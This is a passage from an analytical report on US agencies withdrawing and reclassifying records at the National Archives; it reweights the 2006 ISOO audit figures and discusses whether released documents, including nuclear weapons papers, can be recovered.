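| | Reclassification | Correction of an unauthorised release |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency head, in writing, for each document | An official with power to classify the information |
| What the decision requires | Reclassification must prevent significant and demonstrable damage | The release must have lacked proper authority |
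| Copies already in circulation | The government must be able to recover them without drawing undue attention | For records opened at the National Archives, the official must consider whether removal would significantly reduce the harm or draw attention |
| ISOO's role for records opened at the National Archives | Must approve | Resolves the dispute if the Archivist objects and the information is over 25 years old |
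| Reporting | To the National Security Advisor and ISOO within 30 days | To a senior official in the agency, who reports promptly to ISOO |

The official who decides that a release was unauthorised answers to the agency that has an interest in getting the record back, a weakness the auditors had identified. But the official must now give the Archivist a written description of the record and the specific authority for keeping it classified. Apart from the 318 records at the Bush Library, all the information covered by the audit was more than 25 years old, so the Archivist could have taken any of the other withdrawals to ISOO under this rule, though the records would have stayed closed in the meantime.

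### The objection to retroactive secrecy

Abel uses the term "retroactive classification" for every case in which the government releases a document and later declares it classified. The term covers reclassification, correction, and the first-time classification of a document that was never secret. The rules on reclassification do not apply to this last case. William Leonard, who directed ISOO during the audit, told Abel that classifying an unclassified report after its release might be "very dumb but is not prohibited by the executive order". In 2011 the US military classified a report on Afghan soldiers' attacks on American troops shortly before the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about it, although anyone could still read the report online.

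Abel objects mainly that the practice rarely makes information secret again but does stop law-abiding people from discussing it. In 2000 an auditor gave Congress about fifty recommendations for improving tests of the national missile defence system. The press discussed them, and the *Congressional Record* printed them. When a House subcommittee followed up four years later, it learned that the Defense Department had since classified them. Although a foreign government could still look them up in the *Congressional Record*, the subcommittee could no longer discuss them in open session, and Congress's auditors could not publish a report on them.

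Abel also objects to the burden on people who never agreed to keep secrets. The 2010 regulation tells agencies to brief people without security clearances, as far as practicable, on their "obligation not to disclose" reclassified information, and to ask them to sign an acknowledgement. Abel could find no stated legal basis for that obligation. The journalist James Bamford faced a similar demand some thirty years earlier. He had requested papers on the Justice Department's investigation of illegal wiretapping by the National Security Agency (NSA), and after a ten-month review the department declassified 250 pages and gave them to him. The NSA protested that the papers should never have been released, but the department refused to reverse its decision. Two years later, under a new administration, it reversed the decision, and officials threatened to prosecute Bamford under the espionage laws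 unless he returned the papers. He published the information in a book and was never charged, though Abel thinks a prosecution over retroactively classified papers could succeed in principle.

The Reagan administration answered the same kind of criticism at a congressional hearing in 1982. Garfinkel argued that Carter's ban was too rigid because it stopped the government from protecting an accidentally released document even if only one person had it and was willing to give it back. Richard Willard of the Justice Department said that people make mistakes and that the new power would sometimes let officials correct them, but he also said he could hardly see a justification for classifying information already circulating around the world. It would be perverse to leave a dangerous document open when its only reader is happy to return it. But that example justifies a much smaller power than the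 one agencies have used, and it does not justify classifying recommendations that Congress had already printed.

Abel uses the 1982 defence against the agencies that removed records from the National Archives. If the government created the power to reclassify in order to fix mistaken releases, he argues, agencies can't claim that the limits on that power don't apply because a release was a mistake. This is persuasive for some of the withdrawals, but it overlooks the difference between an agency misjudging its own secrets and releasing another agency's. When an agency releases its own information and later regrets it, it had the authority to make that mistake, and the rules on reclassification should bind it. The emergency agency's 134 records and the CIA's 28 are in this category. When the State Department releases a CIA secret without asking, the CIA has made no decision that it could reverse.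 The agencies were entitled to treat such cases separately if they could show which records were involved, but they removed many records without checking whether they were such cases.

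## How many of the withdrawn records merited secrecy

An agency that had the right to withdraw a record still needed a reason to keep it secret. In the spring of 2006 ISOO checked 1,353 of the withdrawn records against the order's standard for secrecy and judged 64 percent of the withdrawals appropriate, 24 percent inappropriate and 12 percent questionable. Officials, newspapers and campaigners cited these figures to claim that a third of all the removals were wrong. The sample does not support the claim as stated, although the auditors may have been too lenient with the agencies.

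### The auditors' test

Every record in the sample was more than 25 years old, and the order set a higher bar for keeping old information secret than for keeping newer information secret. The auditors checked each record against the order and, where they could get them, against the agencies' declassification guides. They then put it in one of three categories, which the Information Security Oversight Office defined as follows:

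- Appropriate: at least some of the information in the record clearly met the standard for continued classification.
- Questionable: the guide was too vague to settle the matter, the agency's reviewers had treated similar information differently elsewhere in the collection, or the auditors thought from experience that someone needed to do more research.
- Inappropriate: nothing in the record met the standard, or the agency had reclassified it without following the proper procedure.

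Under the first definition, withdrawing a ten-page memo counts as appropriate even if only one name in it is sensitive. The label means that the record contained a secret, but the agency may not have needed to withdraw all of it. Often an agency could have blacked out the sensitive part and returned the rest to the shelf.

Under the third definition, a record could fail because it held no secrets or because the agency had closed it improperly, whatever it held. All 134 of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's records failed only because closing them was a banned reclassification.

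### The results

The auditors drew separate samples from five of the eight groups of re-reviews.

| Re-review | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, State Department files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, "Internet collection" | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
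| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **All sampled records** | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

Leaving aside the emergency agency, the CIA's withdrawals from the State Department boxes were the least justified. In many cases its reviewers had pulled a paper because it mentioned the CIA in the most innocuous way, or because it contained the word "intelligence" without mentioning the agency. Some of the papers that didn't merit withdrawal were unclassified ones that the CIA had marked as camouflage. In the Internet collection, most of the inappropriate withdrawals were papers that the CIA had apparently declassified itself.

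### Weighting the sample

The auditors sampled slightly more records from the State Department boxes than from the Air Force's withdrawals, although the Air Force had withdrawn more than five times as many. This was a sensible way to compare the re-reviews with one another, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many records are in it and hardly at all on the size of the collection. A few hundred records from each was about right. But adding the samples together gives a poor estimate for the withdrawals as a whole, because the Air Force supplied 80 percent of the withdrawn records in these five groups and only 30 percent of the sample.

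Multiplying each group's percentages by the number of records withdrawn in that group gives a better estimate. For example, 74 percent of the Air Force's 17,702 records is 13,099. The auditors published no weighted estimate, so the table below is this report's own calculation from their percentages. Some row and column totals are off by one because of rounding.

| Re-review | Records withdrawn | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
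|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 13,099 | 3,186 | 1,416 |
| CIA, State Department files | 3,147 | 1,574 | 566 | 1,007 |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 800 | 16 | 0 |
| CIA, "Internet collection" | 254 | 198 | 23 | 33 |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| **Total** | 22,053 | 15,671 | 3,792 | 2,590 |
| **Share of total** | 100% | 71% | 17% | 12% |

Under this estimate, the share of clearly wrong withdrawals falls from 24 to 12 percent, and the share of doubtful ones rises from 12 to 17 percent.

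### The claim that a third were wrong

The auditors wrote only about "the sampled records", but others were less careful and applied the results to all the withdrawn records. Weinstein, in *Next Steps from Archivist of the United States Allen Weinstein*, added the 24 and 12 percent together and said that more than one in three of the documents removed "should not have been tampered with". The Associated Press, in a report published as History News Network's *Archives*, wrote that agencies had resealed one record in three without justification. The *New York Times*, in an article excerpted in History News Network's *Allen Weinstein*, went further and said that more than a third of the withdrawn documents contained no sensitive information that justified classifying them. Center for Effective Government's *National Archives Reclassification Revealed* (2006) put the number at more than 8,500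 of 25,000 and attributed this estimate to the audit, which contains no such figure.

Two other sources were more accurate. Meredith Fuchs, general counsel of the National Security Archive (2006), said that between 24 and 36 percent of the withdrawn records should have stayed open, a range that at least allows for the doubtful ones. William Leonard, ISOO's director, was the most exact. He said that 36 percent did not *clearly* meet the standard for classification, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Archives audit shows 1 in 3 records improperly reclassified* (2006).

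All of these figures come from the pooled sample. With weighting, about 29 percent of the withdrawals in the sampled groups were not clearly right. "A third" is a little too high if doubtful records count as mistakes, but nearly three times too high if only clear mistakes count. The *Times*' version is the hardest to defend, because the auditors never ruled that the doubtful records or the emergency agency's 134 contained nothing sensitive.

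Much therefore depends on the doubtful records, and the reasons for doubt differed. The doubtful records in the CIA's two groups included minutes and agendas from the late 1940s and early 1950s, in which intelligence officials discussed National Intelligence Estimates (the intelligence agencies' joint formal judgements on foreign questions). The auditors did not know whether the estimates themselves were still secret, but expected a little research to show that most of these papers should have stayed open. The Air Force's records were often doubtful because the guide was not specific enough or the information was borderline, and the auditors accepted that some of it may have been properly secret when the reviewers marked it. Clear mistakes make up 12 percent of the withdrawn records, and counting all the CIA's doubtful records as mistakes raises that to only 14 percent. More than four-fifths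 of the doubtful records belong to the Air Force, and there is much less reason to count those as mistakes.

### Weaknesses of the sample

The auditors had about two months and wanted random samples, but many of the boxes were in use. For the State Department files, they planned to take ten records from each of 42 boxes. They reached 27 and took more records than planned from some of them. Archivists had not finished processing some of the boxes, others were at the centre that handles referrals, the CIA was scanning the collection, and a group working on Nazi and Japanese war crimes records was reviewing some boxes. The archivists had also given the 1995 review and the later re-review identical project and tab numbers, so the auditors had to compare the withdrawn papers with the notices in the open boxes to learn which review had removed each record.

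The Air Force sample had similar problems. The auditors started from a list of 589 projects, usually one box each, picked every third project and meant to review two records from each box. When a box was missing, they took the next relevant one on the shelf. Finding a box usually took longer than reviewing its contents. The list left out boxes that archivists had not yet processed, which held about half of the records the Air Force had marked. The auditors later added records from important groups of files that were underrepresented in their first selection, but they did not start the selection again.

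If the Air Force sample had been random, its 74 percent would have a margin of error of about four points. Nobody can estimate the error from choosing boxes by availability, or say with confidence whether it raised or lowered the figure. Archivists sometimes processed a box only after a reader had asked for it, so the sample may overrepresent files that interested historians.

The guides were also a problem. The interagency panel that hears declassification appeals had approved the CIA's guide, but the guide's categories were very broad, which makes it easier for a record to pass as appropriate. The auditors also did not have the handbook that the CIA's reviewers used to apply the guide. The Air Force's guide was detailed but still a draft awaiting the panel's approval. The auditors had no guide for many of the more than twenty other offices to which the Air Force wanted to refer records,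 so they relied on the order and on their own experience as staff to the appeals panel.

The auditors sampled nothing from three groups, which held 3,262 records, or 13 percent of the total:

- The Energy Department's 2,164 referrals, which the department said it had made partly for reasons such as privacy.
- The CIA's 780 records from various collections, which the auditors learned about late.
- The 318 records at the George H. W. Bush Library, which were less than 25 years old and faced a lower bar for secrecy. The auditors also cited the shortage of time.

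Because of these gaps, the shares for all 25,315 records can only be given as ranges. The share of withdrawals that were clearly wrong is 10 percent if every unsampled withdrawal was justified and 23 percent if none was. On the same assumptions, the share that were either clearly wrong or doubtful is between 25 and 38 percent. A third could therefore be the share of wrong and doubtful withdrawals together, but not of clearly wrong ones alone, unless the auditors were mistaken about many of the records they approved.

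### What the agencies decided later

There is some evidence that the auditors judged too many withdrawals appropriate. At the Kennedy Library they found 98 percent of their sample appropriate and none of it clearly inappropriate. But the library had already sent many of its records to the agencies whose information they contained, and the agencies cleared most of those they decided on. Of the first 405 records, the agencies found 319 to be unclassified or fit for full release. They wanted 62 kept partly secret and 18 entirely secret, and had yet to decide on six. Of a later group of 612, they had decided on 269 by April 2006 and cleared 156 of those in full.

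The library withdrew only about 200 of the 405 records, so not all of the 319 were withdrawn, but this explains only part of the gap. At most 86 of the 405 needed any secrecy or were awaiting a decision, so at least 114 of the 200 must have been fit for full release. Adding the 156 from the later group gives about 270 of the library's 816 withdrawn records, or a third. A representative sample of 251 should have contained about 80 of them.

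The auditors gave no explanation. They may have been judging whether the library was right to refer a record, rather than whether its contents still merited secrecy. They wrote that they used the guidance the library's staff had at the time of withdrawal and assessed "the appropriateness of referrals". An archivist who finds a paper that the library had no authority to declassify is right to send it to the agency concerned, even if the agency then releases it. If the auditors applied that test, the 98 percent shows that the staff were good at identifying papers outside their authority, but not that those papers merited secrecy. Or some of the papers may have met the standard for secrecy and been released anyway, since an agency need not withhold everything it could.

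The puzzle matters beyond Boston because the Air Force had marked about three-quarters of its records for referral to other offices. If the auditors asked only whether each referral was reasonable, the Air Force's 74 percent includes records that their owners would have released on request, so both that figure and the weighted 71 percent are too high.

The CIA's own assessments of the State Department boxes also suggest that the auditors overestimated how many records merited secrecy. The CIA's first pass accounted for about half of the eventual 3,147 withdrawn records. The agency proposed to release 32 percent of these in full, classify parts of 68 percent, and classify less than 1 percent entirely. According to the auditors, the other half consisted of unclassified records. On those figures, only about a third of the withdrawn records held anything secret, but the auditors put the share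 at half. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Director’s Message*, attached to the audit, Leonard admitted that his team had faced an "impossible task" in telling records with real secrets from those marked classified only to hide other records, so the auditors may have counted some of the latter as secret.

After the audit, Weinstein asked the agencies to review the records they had withdrawn. In September 2006 the National Archives (2006) reported that the CIA expected to release 85 percent of its records from the 55 boxes in full and 10 percent with redactions, and to withhold 5 percent. If those estimates proved accurate, and if they refer to the withdrawn records, as the context suggests, only 15 percent of those records contained anything the CIA still wanted to protect. The Air Force expected to release 95 percent of its records either in full or redacted, but that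 figure doesn't show how many contained secrets, because it combines records that need no redaction with records that do.

The CIA was under public criticism by then and may have become more willing to release records, so its new estimate is an imperfect check on the auditors' judgement. Using 15 percent instead of 50 for the State Department boxes lowers the weighted share of appropriate withdrawals from 71 to 66 percent. A similar review of the Air Force's records could change that share much more, because each ten-point change in the Air Force's result moves it by eight points.

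### How reviewers came to withdraw the wrong records

The auditors accepted many withdrawals only because of a name in the record. In the Internet collection, about 45 percent of the appropriate withdrawals qualified solely because a CIA official's name appeared in the list of people who received a copy. If these were not counted as appropriate, the share of appropriate withdrawals in that sample would fall from 78 to about 43 percent. The name was nearly always one of two, and the CIA had clearly declassified one of them before, perhaps in another context. A significant number of the State Department records also qualified only because of a name on a copy list.

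The Information Security Oversight Office was plainly unimpressed by many of these closures. Very often the name belonged to a senior official who had worked at an intelligence agency's headquarters in the 1950s and was most likely dead. Nothing suggested that he had ever worked under cover, and the agency had already published his position in other declassified records. The auditors still counted such records as appropriate because they were applying the CIA's approved guide. Other laws can protect the names of intelligence employees, so an agency might have had grounds to black out a name even without classifying it, but it could have done that without withdrawing the whole record.

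The Air Force's mistakes often came instead from changes in its rules. It revised its guide several times after the search began, and each version let reviewers declassify more. The auditors used the latest version. In many of the 8 percent of cases they called inappropriate, the information that had led a reviewer to mark the record was no longer secret under that version, though it may have been at the time. It is therefore unfair to judge the reviewers by the 8 percent, but the figure is still a fair measure of how many of the records ought to have been open in 2006, which matters more to a researcher looking for a paper.

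Reviewers were least accurate when protecting other agencies' information. The Air Force's decisions were more often right about the intelligence methods that had started its search, or about CIA information, than about information belonging to the twenty or more other agencies. Its reviewers typically left little or no documentation for referrals involving those agencies. The auditors found the same pattern across the re-reviews. Agencies had first released these records because they failed to recognise one another's information. When they tried to correct this, they flagged records that contained no such information, or whose information no longer needed protection.

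Incentives help explain this. A reviewer who missed another agency's secret risked repeating the mistake that the search was meant to correct, but he faced almost no consequences for an unnecessary flag. The extra work fell on the agency that had to decide and the archivists who had to process the box, and the reader who wanted it had to wait. A referral was meant to put the question to the agency concerned, but it often worked as a closure because nobody sent it. In 2006 the Energy Department's flagged records were still waiting for referral, as were 318 at the Bush Library that staff had identified four years earlier. More than 932 boxes that archivists had set aside for re-review had yet to return to the open shelves.

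The auditors blamed the mistakes on the agencies' quality control, their own office's oversight, and the National Archives, which they said had given in too readily. Archivists had noticed that something was wrong. In an internal report from April 2005, obtained by the Associated Press and quoted by History News Network, an official complained that the Air Force team was expanding its search to files "well beyond recognized rationality". When archivists did resist, especially at the presidential libraries, agencies sometimes reconsidered and dropped their requests, which suggests that at least some of the mistakes were easy to prevent.

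### What Leonard concluded about the wider system

In his message, Leonard called the faults "reflective of challenges confronting the classification system as a whole", not just a problem of old archives. Trained reviewers with the latest guides had been "clearly right only 64% of the time". He asked readers to consider what this implied for the more than three million people with security clearances, who could at least in theory classify new documents by carrying over information that was already classified.

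The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* described the audit as in effect a snapshot of classification throughout the government. It inferred that a sizeable fraction of agencies' classification decisions had no legitimate national security basis.

The 64 percent figure is an unreliable measure of how accurate trained reviewers are. It counts the emergency agency's 134 records as errors, although no one had ruled on their contents, and leaving them out raises the figure to 71 percent. The CIA's decoys were deliberate, so they don't show whether its reviewers could recognise a secret. The Air Force's reviewers made their decisions before much of the latest guide was written.

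Extending the figure to the whole government is even harder. The auditors examined papers at least 25 years old that had already been open to the public and that someone had then singled out as suspicious. Most classification decisions concern new documents, which can be classified under a lower standard. Agencies reported about 20.6 million such decisions in the 2006 fiscal year, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2006 Report to the President* (2007), and we can infer little about their error rate from the rate for old State Department memos.

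Leonard's broader diagnosis is better supported than his number. The 2007 report repeated that much classified information "should never have been classified in the first place", citing the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose evidence had nothing to do with the archives. The causes the auditors found, such as vague guides and a habit of marking anything that might concern another agency, will also produce mistakes in new files as easily as in those from 1950.

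The rules already allowed most of his remedies. He asked agency heads to write more specific guides, to check samples of their current classified documents routinely, and to consider appointing impartial officials whose only job would be to look for information that should not be secret. He also wanted them to report on their progress within 120 days and to encourage employees to challenge classifications they thought wrong. The order already provided for challenges, sanctions and audits, but he said "they just haven't been used," the Federation of American Scientists reported.

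## Whether a released record can be recovered

Researchers had been reading and photocopying the withdrawn records for years before the agencies removed them. Even when a record merited secrecy, removing it could make it secret again only if hardly anyone had a copy.

How fully the government can recover a released record depends on how many copies lie outside its control, who holds them, and how easily other people can find and reproduce them. The number of copies is a poor guide by itself. The government can recover a record almost completely if the only photocopy belongs to a historian who will hand it over, but not if a foreign intelligence service has it. Since 2003 the executive order has legally allowed agencies to reclassify information only if it can be recovered, but agencies that called their withdrawals corrections did not have to meet this condition.

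The government once succeeded in having a large print run destroyed. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons programme, objected that a forthcoming *Scientific American* article by the physicist Hans Bethe revealed secrets of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine reluctantly changed the article, and it recalled and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. This was possible because a single publisher could reach all the copies and agreed to destroy them. The National Archives was in a much worse position, because nothing in a box of records shows which ones have been photocopied.

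### Where copies of Aid's examples survived

For each of the 15 examples in his report, Aid noted where another copy could be found. The auditors concluded that agencies had withdrawn only 11 of the 15, but his notes are still the best evidence of where copies ended up.

| Where a copy survived | Examples |
|---|---|
| A printed volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States* | 2 |
| A microfiche supplement to that series, also on a State Department website | 5 |
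| CREST, the CIA's database of declassified records | 1 |
| Another State Department file on the open shelves | 1 |
| Aid's own photocopies from 1996 | 6 |

The eight missing papers that Aid described as available elsewhere were in the printed volumes, the microfiche or the database. Readers could search the database, CREST (the CIA Records Search Tool), at computers in the College Park library. A researcher who found a withdrawal notice in place of one paper, a letter of May 1951, could have walked to the library and read a scan of the letter.

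In another State Department file, reviewers had removed two top-secret letters from one box, while copies of both sat in a different box on the open shelves. The letters, from October 1946, were between the acting Secretary of State and Hoyt Vandenberg, the director of central intelligence. Offices file duplicates separately, so a reviewer who wants to remove a document has to find every copy.

Aid's list can't show how many of the 25,315 withdrawn records had copies elsewhere, because he could cite a record only if he had copied it himself or found another copy. Most of his examples also came from State Department files on intelligence in the late 1940s and early 1950s, a subject on which the department had published a volume in 1996. The Air Force's 17,702 records may have included many that no researcher ever copied.

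Meredith Fuchs of the National Security Archive told Nextgov that it was "ridiculous" to call a document classified when "everybody has copies of it". That is fair for the published papers, but an exaggeration for the six that survived as photocopies. Until February 2006, only Aid and anyone else who had obtained the same pages had copies of those six. An agency that knew about Aid's copies could at least have asked him for them. Once the National Security Archive posted them on its website, anyone could download them, so asking Aid would have been pointless.

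### The warning to the Air Force

Officials at the National Archives saw this problem well before the scandal. In September 2003 the State Department's advisory committee of historians discussed papers that the Air Force and the Energy Department wanted withdrawn. According to the minutes, which Aid quotes, the National Archives had told the Air Force that withdrawing documents widely available elsewhere would be "self-defeating". An official said that about 2,000 documents in State Department records were at issue, some of them already published in *Foreign Relations*. An Energy Department official had nevertheless told the National Archives to reclassify some published papers.

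Robert Schulzinger, a historian on the committee, saw no sense in agencies removing a document that *Foreign Relations* had printed, but he saw some in their withholding an unpublished document that contained the same type of information. The unpublished document might give a date or a place that the published one left out. If it only repeats the published one, the argument fails, and a reviewer has to compare the two to find out.

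Air Force reviewers at the National Archives said their real aim was to assess the damage by working out how much had got out that should have stayed secret. An agency can do that without removing anything. It can list what was on the shelves and change any plans or methods the papers had exposed, which is sensible whether or not the papers can be recovered. But according to the minutes, the Air Force itself took a harder line than its reviewers, and nobody at the meeting knew what it would decide.

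In its 2006 audit, the Information Security Oversight Office found that agencies had often withdrawn records because they could keep them classified, and had seldom considered whether they should. It listed what the National Archives needs to know before any withdrawal:

- how long the record has been open to the public;
- how often researchers have requested the box that contains it;
- how far government and private publications have cited or printed the record, or the information in it.

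The first two measure how many people had the chance to make a copy, and the National Archives can check both in its own files. But it counts requests by the box, and a researcher who asks for a box may copy everything in it or nothing. The third is the most informative because a published copy certainly exists, but it takes the most work to check.

The National Archives had a poor chance of making the 55 boxes of State Department records secret again when it pulled them in 1999. The boxes had been open for about four years, researchers had used them, and the State Department had printed some of the contents. The CIA could have learned much of this from the printed volumes in the library.

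Long afterwards, agencies were still failing to check whether records had already been declassified. Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon II* (2020) describes its author's 2011 request to the National Archives for a file on a Cold War nuclear alert programme. The Defense Department refused to release one document in the file. After an appeal that took about five years, the department approved a partial release, and the National Archives sent a copy with nearly everything blacked out. The author then recognised it as a document that the government's appeals panel had declassified in 2009.

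### Copies on a computer

The CIA ran the CREST database, so it had more control over CREST than over any box at College Park. But by the time it pulled about 100 pages in 2003, four to six years after declassifying them, Aid and other researchers had already printed some. By 2006, Aid had repeatedly requested the pages under the Freedom of Information Act without success. The auditors confirmed that records had disappeared from CREST and said they would raise this with the CIA separately.

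The CIA fully recovered any page that nobody had printed, but the removal did not affect existing printouts. Conditions were about as favourable as they get for an agency that regrets a release, since there was one official copy, on one system, which readers had to visit College Park to use. Even so, some pages were beyond the agency's control within a few years.

A researcher's online collection prompted the CIA's 2005 search. Removing the paper originals from the National Archives did not affect the copies already online. Removal could still keep readers from seeing other papers in the same files that the researcher had not posted, and those were the only ones the CIA had much chance of recovering.

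### Weapons reports at Los Alamos

The best test of recoverability among the older cases involved far more dangerous material. From 1971 to 1976, the government's nuclear agencies hurriedly declassified nearly 1.5 million documents, and some of the reviewers lacked the technical knowledge to judge them. GAO, Congress's auditor (then called the General Accounting Office), reported on the results in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979). One very sensitive document had been available in the public section of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico from July 1975 until someone noticed it in May 1979. Nobody had kept a record of who had read or copied it.

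GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reports testimony from an expert who had taken part in the review that the release of one highly sensitive document was the most serious breach of security since the Second World War. About 6 percent of the documents in one group that officials rechecked had been wrongly declassified. Anyone interested could have found the reports through published lists and obtained them from libraries run by the Department of Energy or its contractors. GAO thought the department's efforts to retrieve the most sensitive document did not seem aimed at getting it back quickly, and concluded that nobody could determine whether copies were in unauthorised hands. The Los Angeles Times' *Lax Security Gave Spies Access to Weapons Labs, Report Finds* later cited a congressional committee's finding that Los Alamos had improperly declassified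 more than 100 weapon-design documents.

The discovery came while the government was in court trying to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge had blocked the article in March 1979. The magazine's lawyers argued that two weapons reports at Los Alamos had already made the secret public, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the three concepts the government called essential. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the ban. The library had taken the reports off its public shelves as soon as the error was discovered, and the judge could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained them. He ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain.

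So the court, uncertain about copies, ruled in favour of secrecy. Information may still be worth protecting if nobody knows whether an enemy has it, and the judge had no better evidence. But a government that keeps no record of readers will always be uncertain, and by this reasoning a library's poor record-keeping strengthens the government's case.

The ban lasted only three more months. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe the discovery of one of the reports as the mortal wound to the government's case in *Born Secret*. They were physicists who had helped the magazine, so they were hardly neutral, but the sequence of events is clear. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a design-your-own-bomb contest as a hobby, worked out a design from public sources and described it in a letter to a senator. The Energy Department classified the letter and got a court order to stop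 a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it anyway on 16 September 1979, and the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*.

Hansen, an amateur, used published material to put together much the same ideas as the two reports, without copying anything at Los Alamos. The government would have faced his letter even if it had found every stray copy of the reports. Recovering a document doesn't recover the information in it if other people can work that information out for themselves. The order against the student newspaper also didn't stop an editor in Wisconsin from printing the letter, and the *Chicago Tribune* had told the government it meant to print parts of it too.

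Nearly thirty years later the Los Alamos library was refusing requests for much less sensitive reports. *Computing at Los Alamos* (Federation of American Scientists, 2008) describes its writer's request for a thirty-year-old history of the laboratory's early computers, including a program that played chess. A librarian said the library could not supply any technical reports until further notice. The writer got a copy elsewhere and put it online.

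### The Iraqi documents website

In March 2006, the month of the House hearing on the withdrawn records, the US government began publishing documents its forces had captured in Iraq. The whole collection contained about 48,000 boxes of papers and tapes. Members of Congress had pressed for the release, and officials hoped that Arabic speakers around the world would help translate the documents.

About a dozen of the documents came from Iraq's atomic bomb programme before the 1991 Gulf War. They contained diagrams, equations and details of firing circuits, explosive triggers and bomb cores. Nuclear experts who saw them told the *New York Times* that they went beyond what was available elsewhere on the internet. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programmes, had already warned American officials about material of this kind. The government took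 the whole site down in early November, after the *Times* said it was about to publish an article.

By then the documents had been online for up to eight months. At College Park someone had to travel to the reading room, find the right box and copy the pages, but anyone with an internet connection could download papers from this site. The government could not recover the downloaded copies. The papers were in Arabic and part of a huge collection. This must have protected them somewhat, though less from a foreign weapons programme with its own translators. Because the papers came from Iraq, Iraqi scientists or officials may also have kept copies that the United States never held.

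### Instructions, secrets and old facts

The auditors wrote that information 25 or 50 years old is, standing alone, "just that, historical information". That describes a memo about leaflet balloons well but technical information poorly. A method for making explosives from common materials works as well now as it did in 1944, and the physics in a 1956 weapons report has not changed.

The National Archives treated such material separately. After the attacks of September 2001, it re-examined some unclassified records on the open shelves, which it called "records of concern", to see whether they might help terrorists. Some of them had once been secret, including the 134 at the Eisenhower Library. The audit covered those 134 but not the rest of this effort. Aid, the historian who exposed the removals, thought this work deserved more attention. He wrote that in February 2006 readers could still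 find sabotage manuals from the Second World War, instructions for making high explosives from ordinary materials, and technical papers on Cold War chemical and biological weapons. He objected that agencies were spending their time on harmless State Department memos instead of removing papers like these.

Recoverability also weakens his case a little. A wartime manual was written for distribution, so the copy at College Park was probably one of many. An unpublished technical paper on a biological weapon is a much better candidate for removal.

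The danger of a release also has to be judged from its contents more than from its subject. In 2009 the government accidentally posted online a draft list of American nuclear sites, prepared for international inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* reported GAO's finding that the release had done no damage. Information in the list was already available on agency websites and in other public documents, and the Energy Department did not increase security at any site.

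After searching the archives, the Department of Energy reported in *Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* that it had compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the nuclear information it found on the shelves. That information concerned weapons stationed in a foreign country in the early 1950s, not weapon design. Steven Aftergood said in Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (2000) that the releases were no "big deal" for the spread of nuclear weapons, and that information about storage sites from thirty years earlier was of little use to anyone.

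Aftergood is convincing about the storage sites, but the department's finding is less reassuring about weapon design. Its evidence of compromise was that someone had used the information. Historians use information by publishing it, where the department can see it, but a government building a bomb would keep its use secret. Some of the papers did concern design. The Department of Energy said that the design information in one group of 489 withdrawn documents was about the early generations of American weapons, from the 1950s and 1960s. Those designs are obsolete for the United States, but they might be good enough for a country trying to build its first weapon.

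How much a reader can do with a document depends on how detailed it is. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that Morland's article would hardly help anyone build a hydrogen bomb, because it described concepts but gave no quantities. A country would still have needed a multibillion-dollar programme to get from the article to a weapon, and a country able to run one could probably work out the concepts for itself. One of the colleagues, George Stanford, was less sure and worried that publication might take away some of the bomb's mystique and encourage research that would otherwise not have begun.

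Recovering only some copies of a record can still be useful, depending on what the record contains. Once a hostile service has learned an informant's name, withdrawing the paper protects nobody, however few people have read it. Many people might misuse detailed instructions, but each has to obtain them separately. If 20 copies are in circulation, removing the easiest one to find can still stop someone who would have looked no further. Those stopped this way are more likely to be careless or poorly funded groups than states, which can send people to search libraries and archives. Partial recovery is therefore most useful against weaker adversaries, and for documents whose details are hard to find or reconstruct elsewhere.

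Withdrawing a record can also protect a single fact if it is done before an adversary goes looking, so an agency with something worth recovering should move fast. The Air Force learned in 1998 that papers on secret intelligence methods were open to the public, but it did not sign its agreement with the National Archives until 2002. Anyone who knew what to look for could have found the papers during those four years.

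## What withdrawal achieves when copies survive

Removing a record from the open shelves can take away its text, the government's confirmation that the text is genuine, and the record's place among the papers it was filed with. If a historian has a photocopy, or the State Department has printed the paper, the text stays public, but removal can still affect the other two.

Agencies care about confirmation because people can doubt a copy. A foreign intelligence service that obtains a photocopied memo has to decide whether it is genuine and complete, unless the agency that holds the original vouches for it.

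### Official acknowledgment

American courts apply this distinction when someone uses the Freedom of Information Act to request a paper whose contents are already public. The act has nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, such as intelligence sources and methods. An agency gives up an exemption for information it has "officially acknowledged". The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, set out the test in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (2021). The requester must point to public information that meets three conditions:

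- It is as specific as the information requested.
- It matches the information requested.
- It became public through an official and documented disclosure.

The court reads the last condition strictly and counts only disclosures by the agency that received the request, not leaks to newspapers or releases by other agencies. It explained in *Afshar v. Department of State* (1983) that official confirmation of a fact can add new information and harm national security even when the press and the public are already speculating about it.

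Like the rule that leaked information stays classified, this prevents a leaker or another agency from giving up an agency's secrets on its behalf. The drawback is that an agency may lawfully refuse to give someone a paper whose text they have already read.

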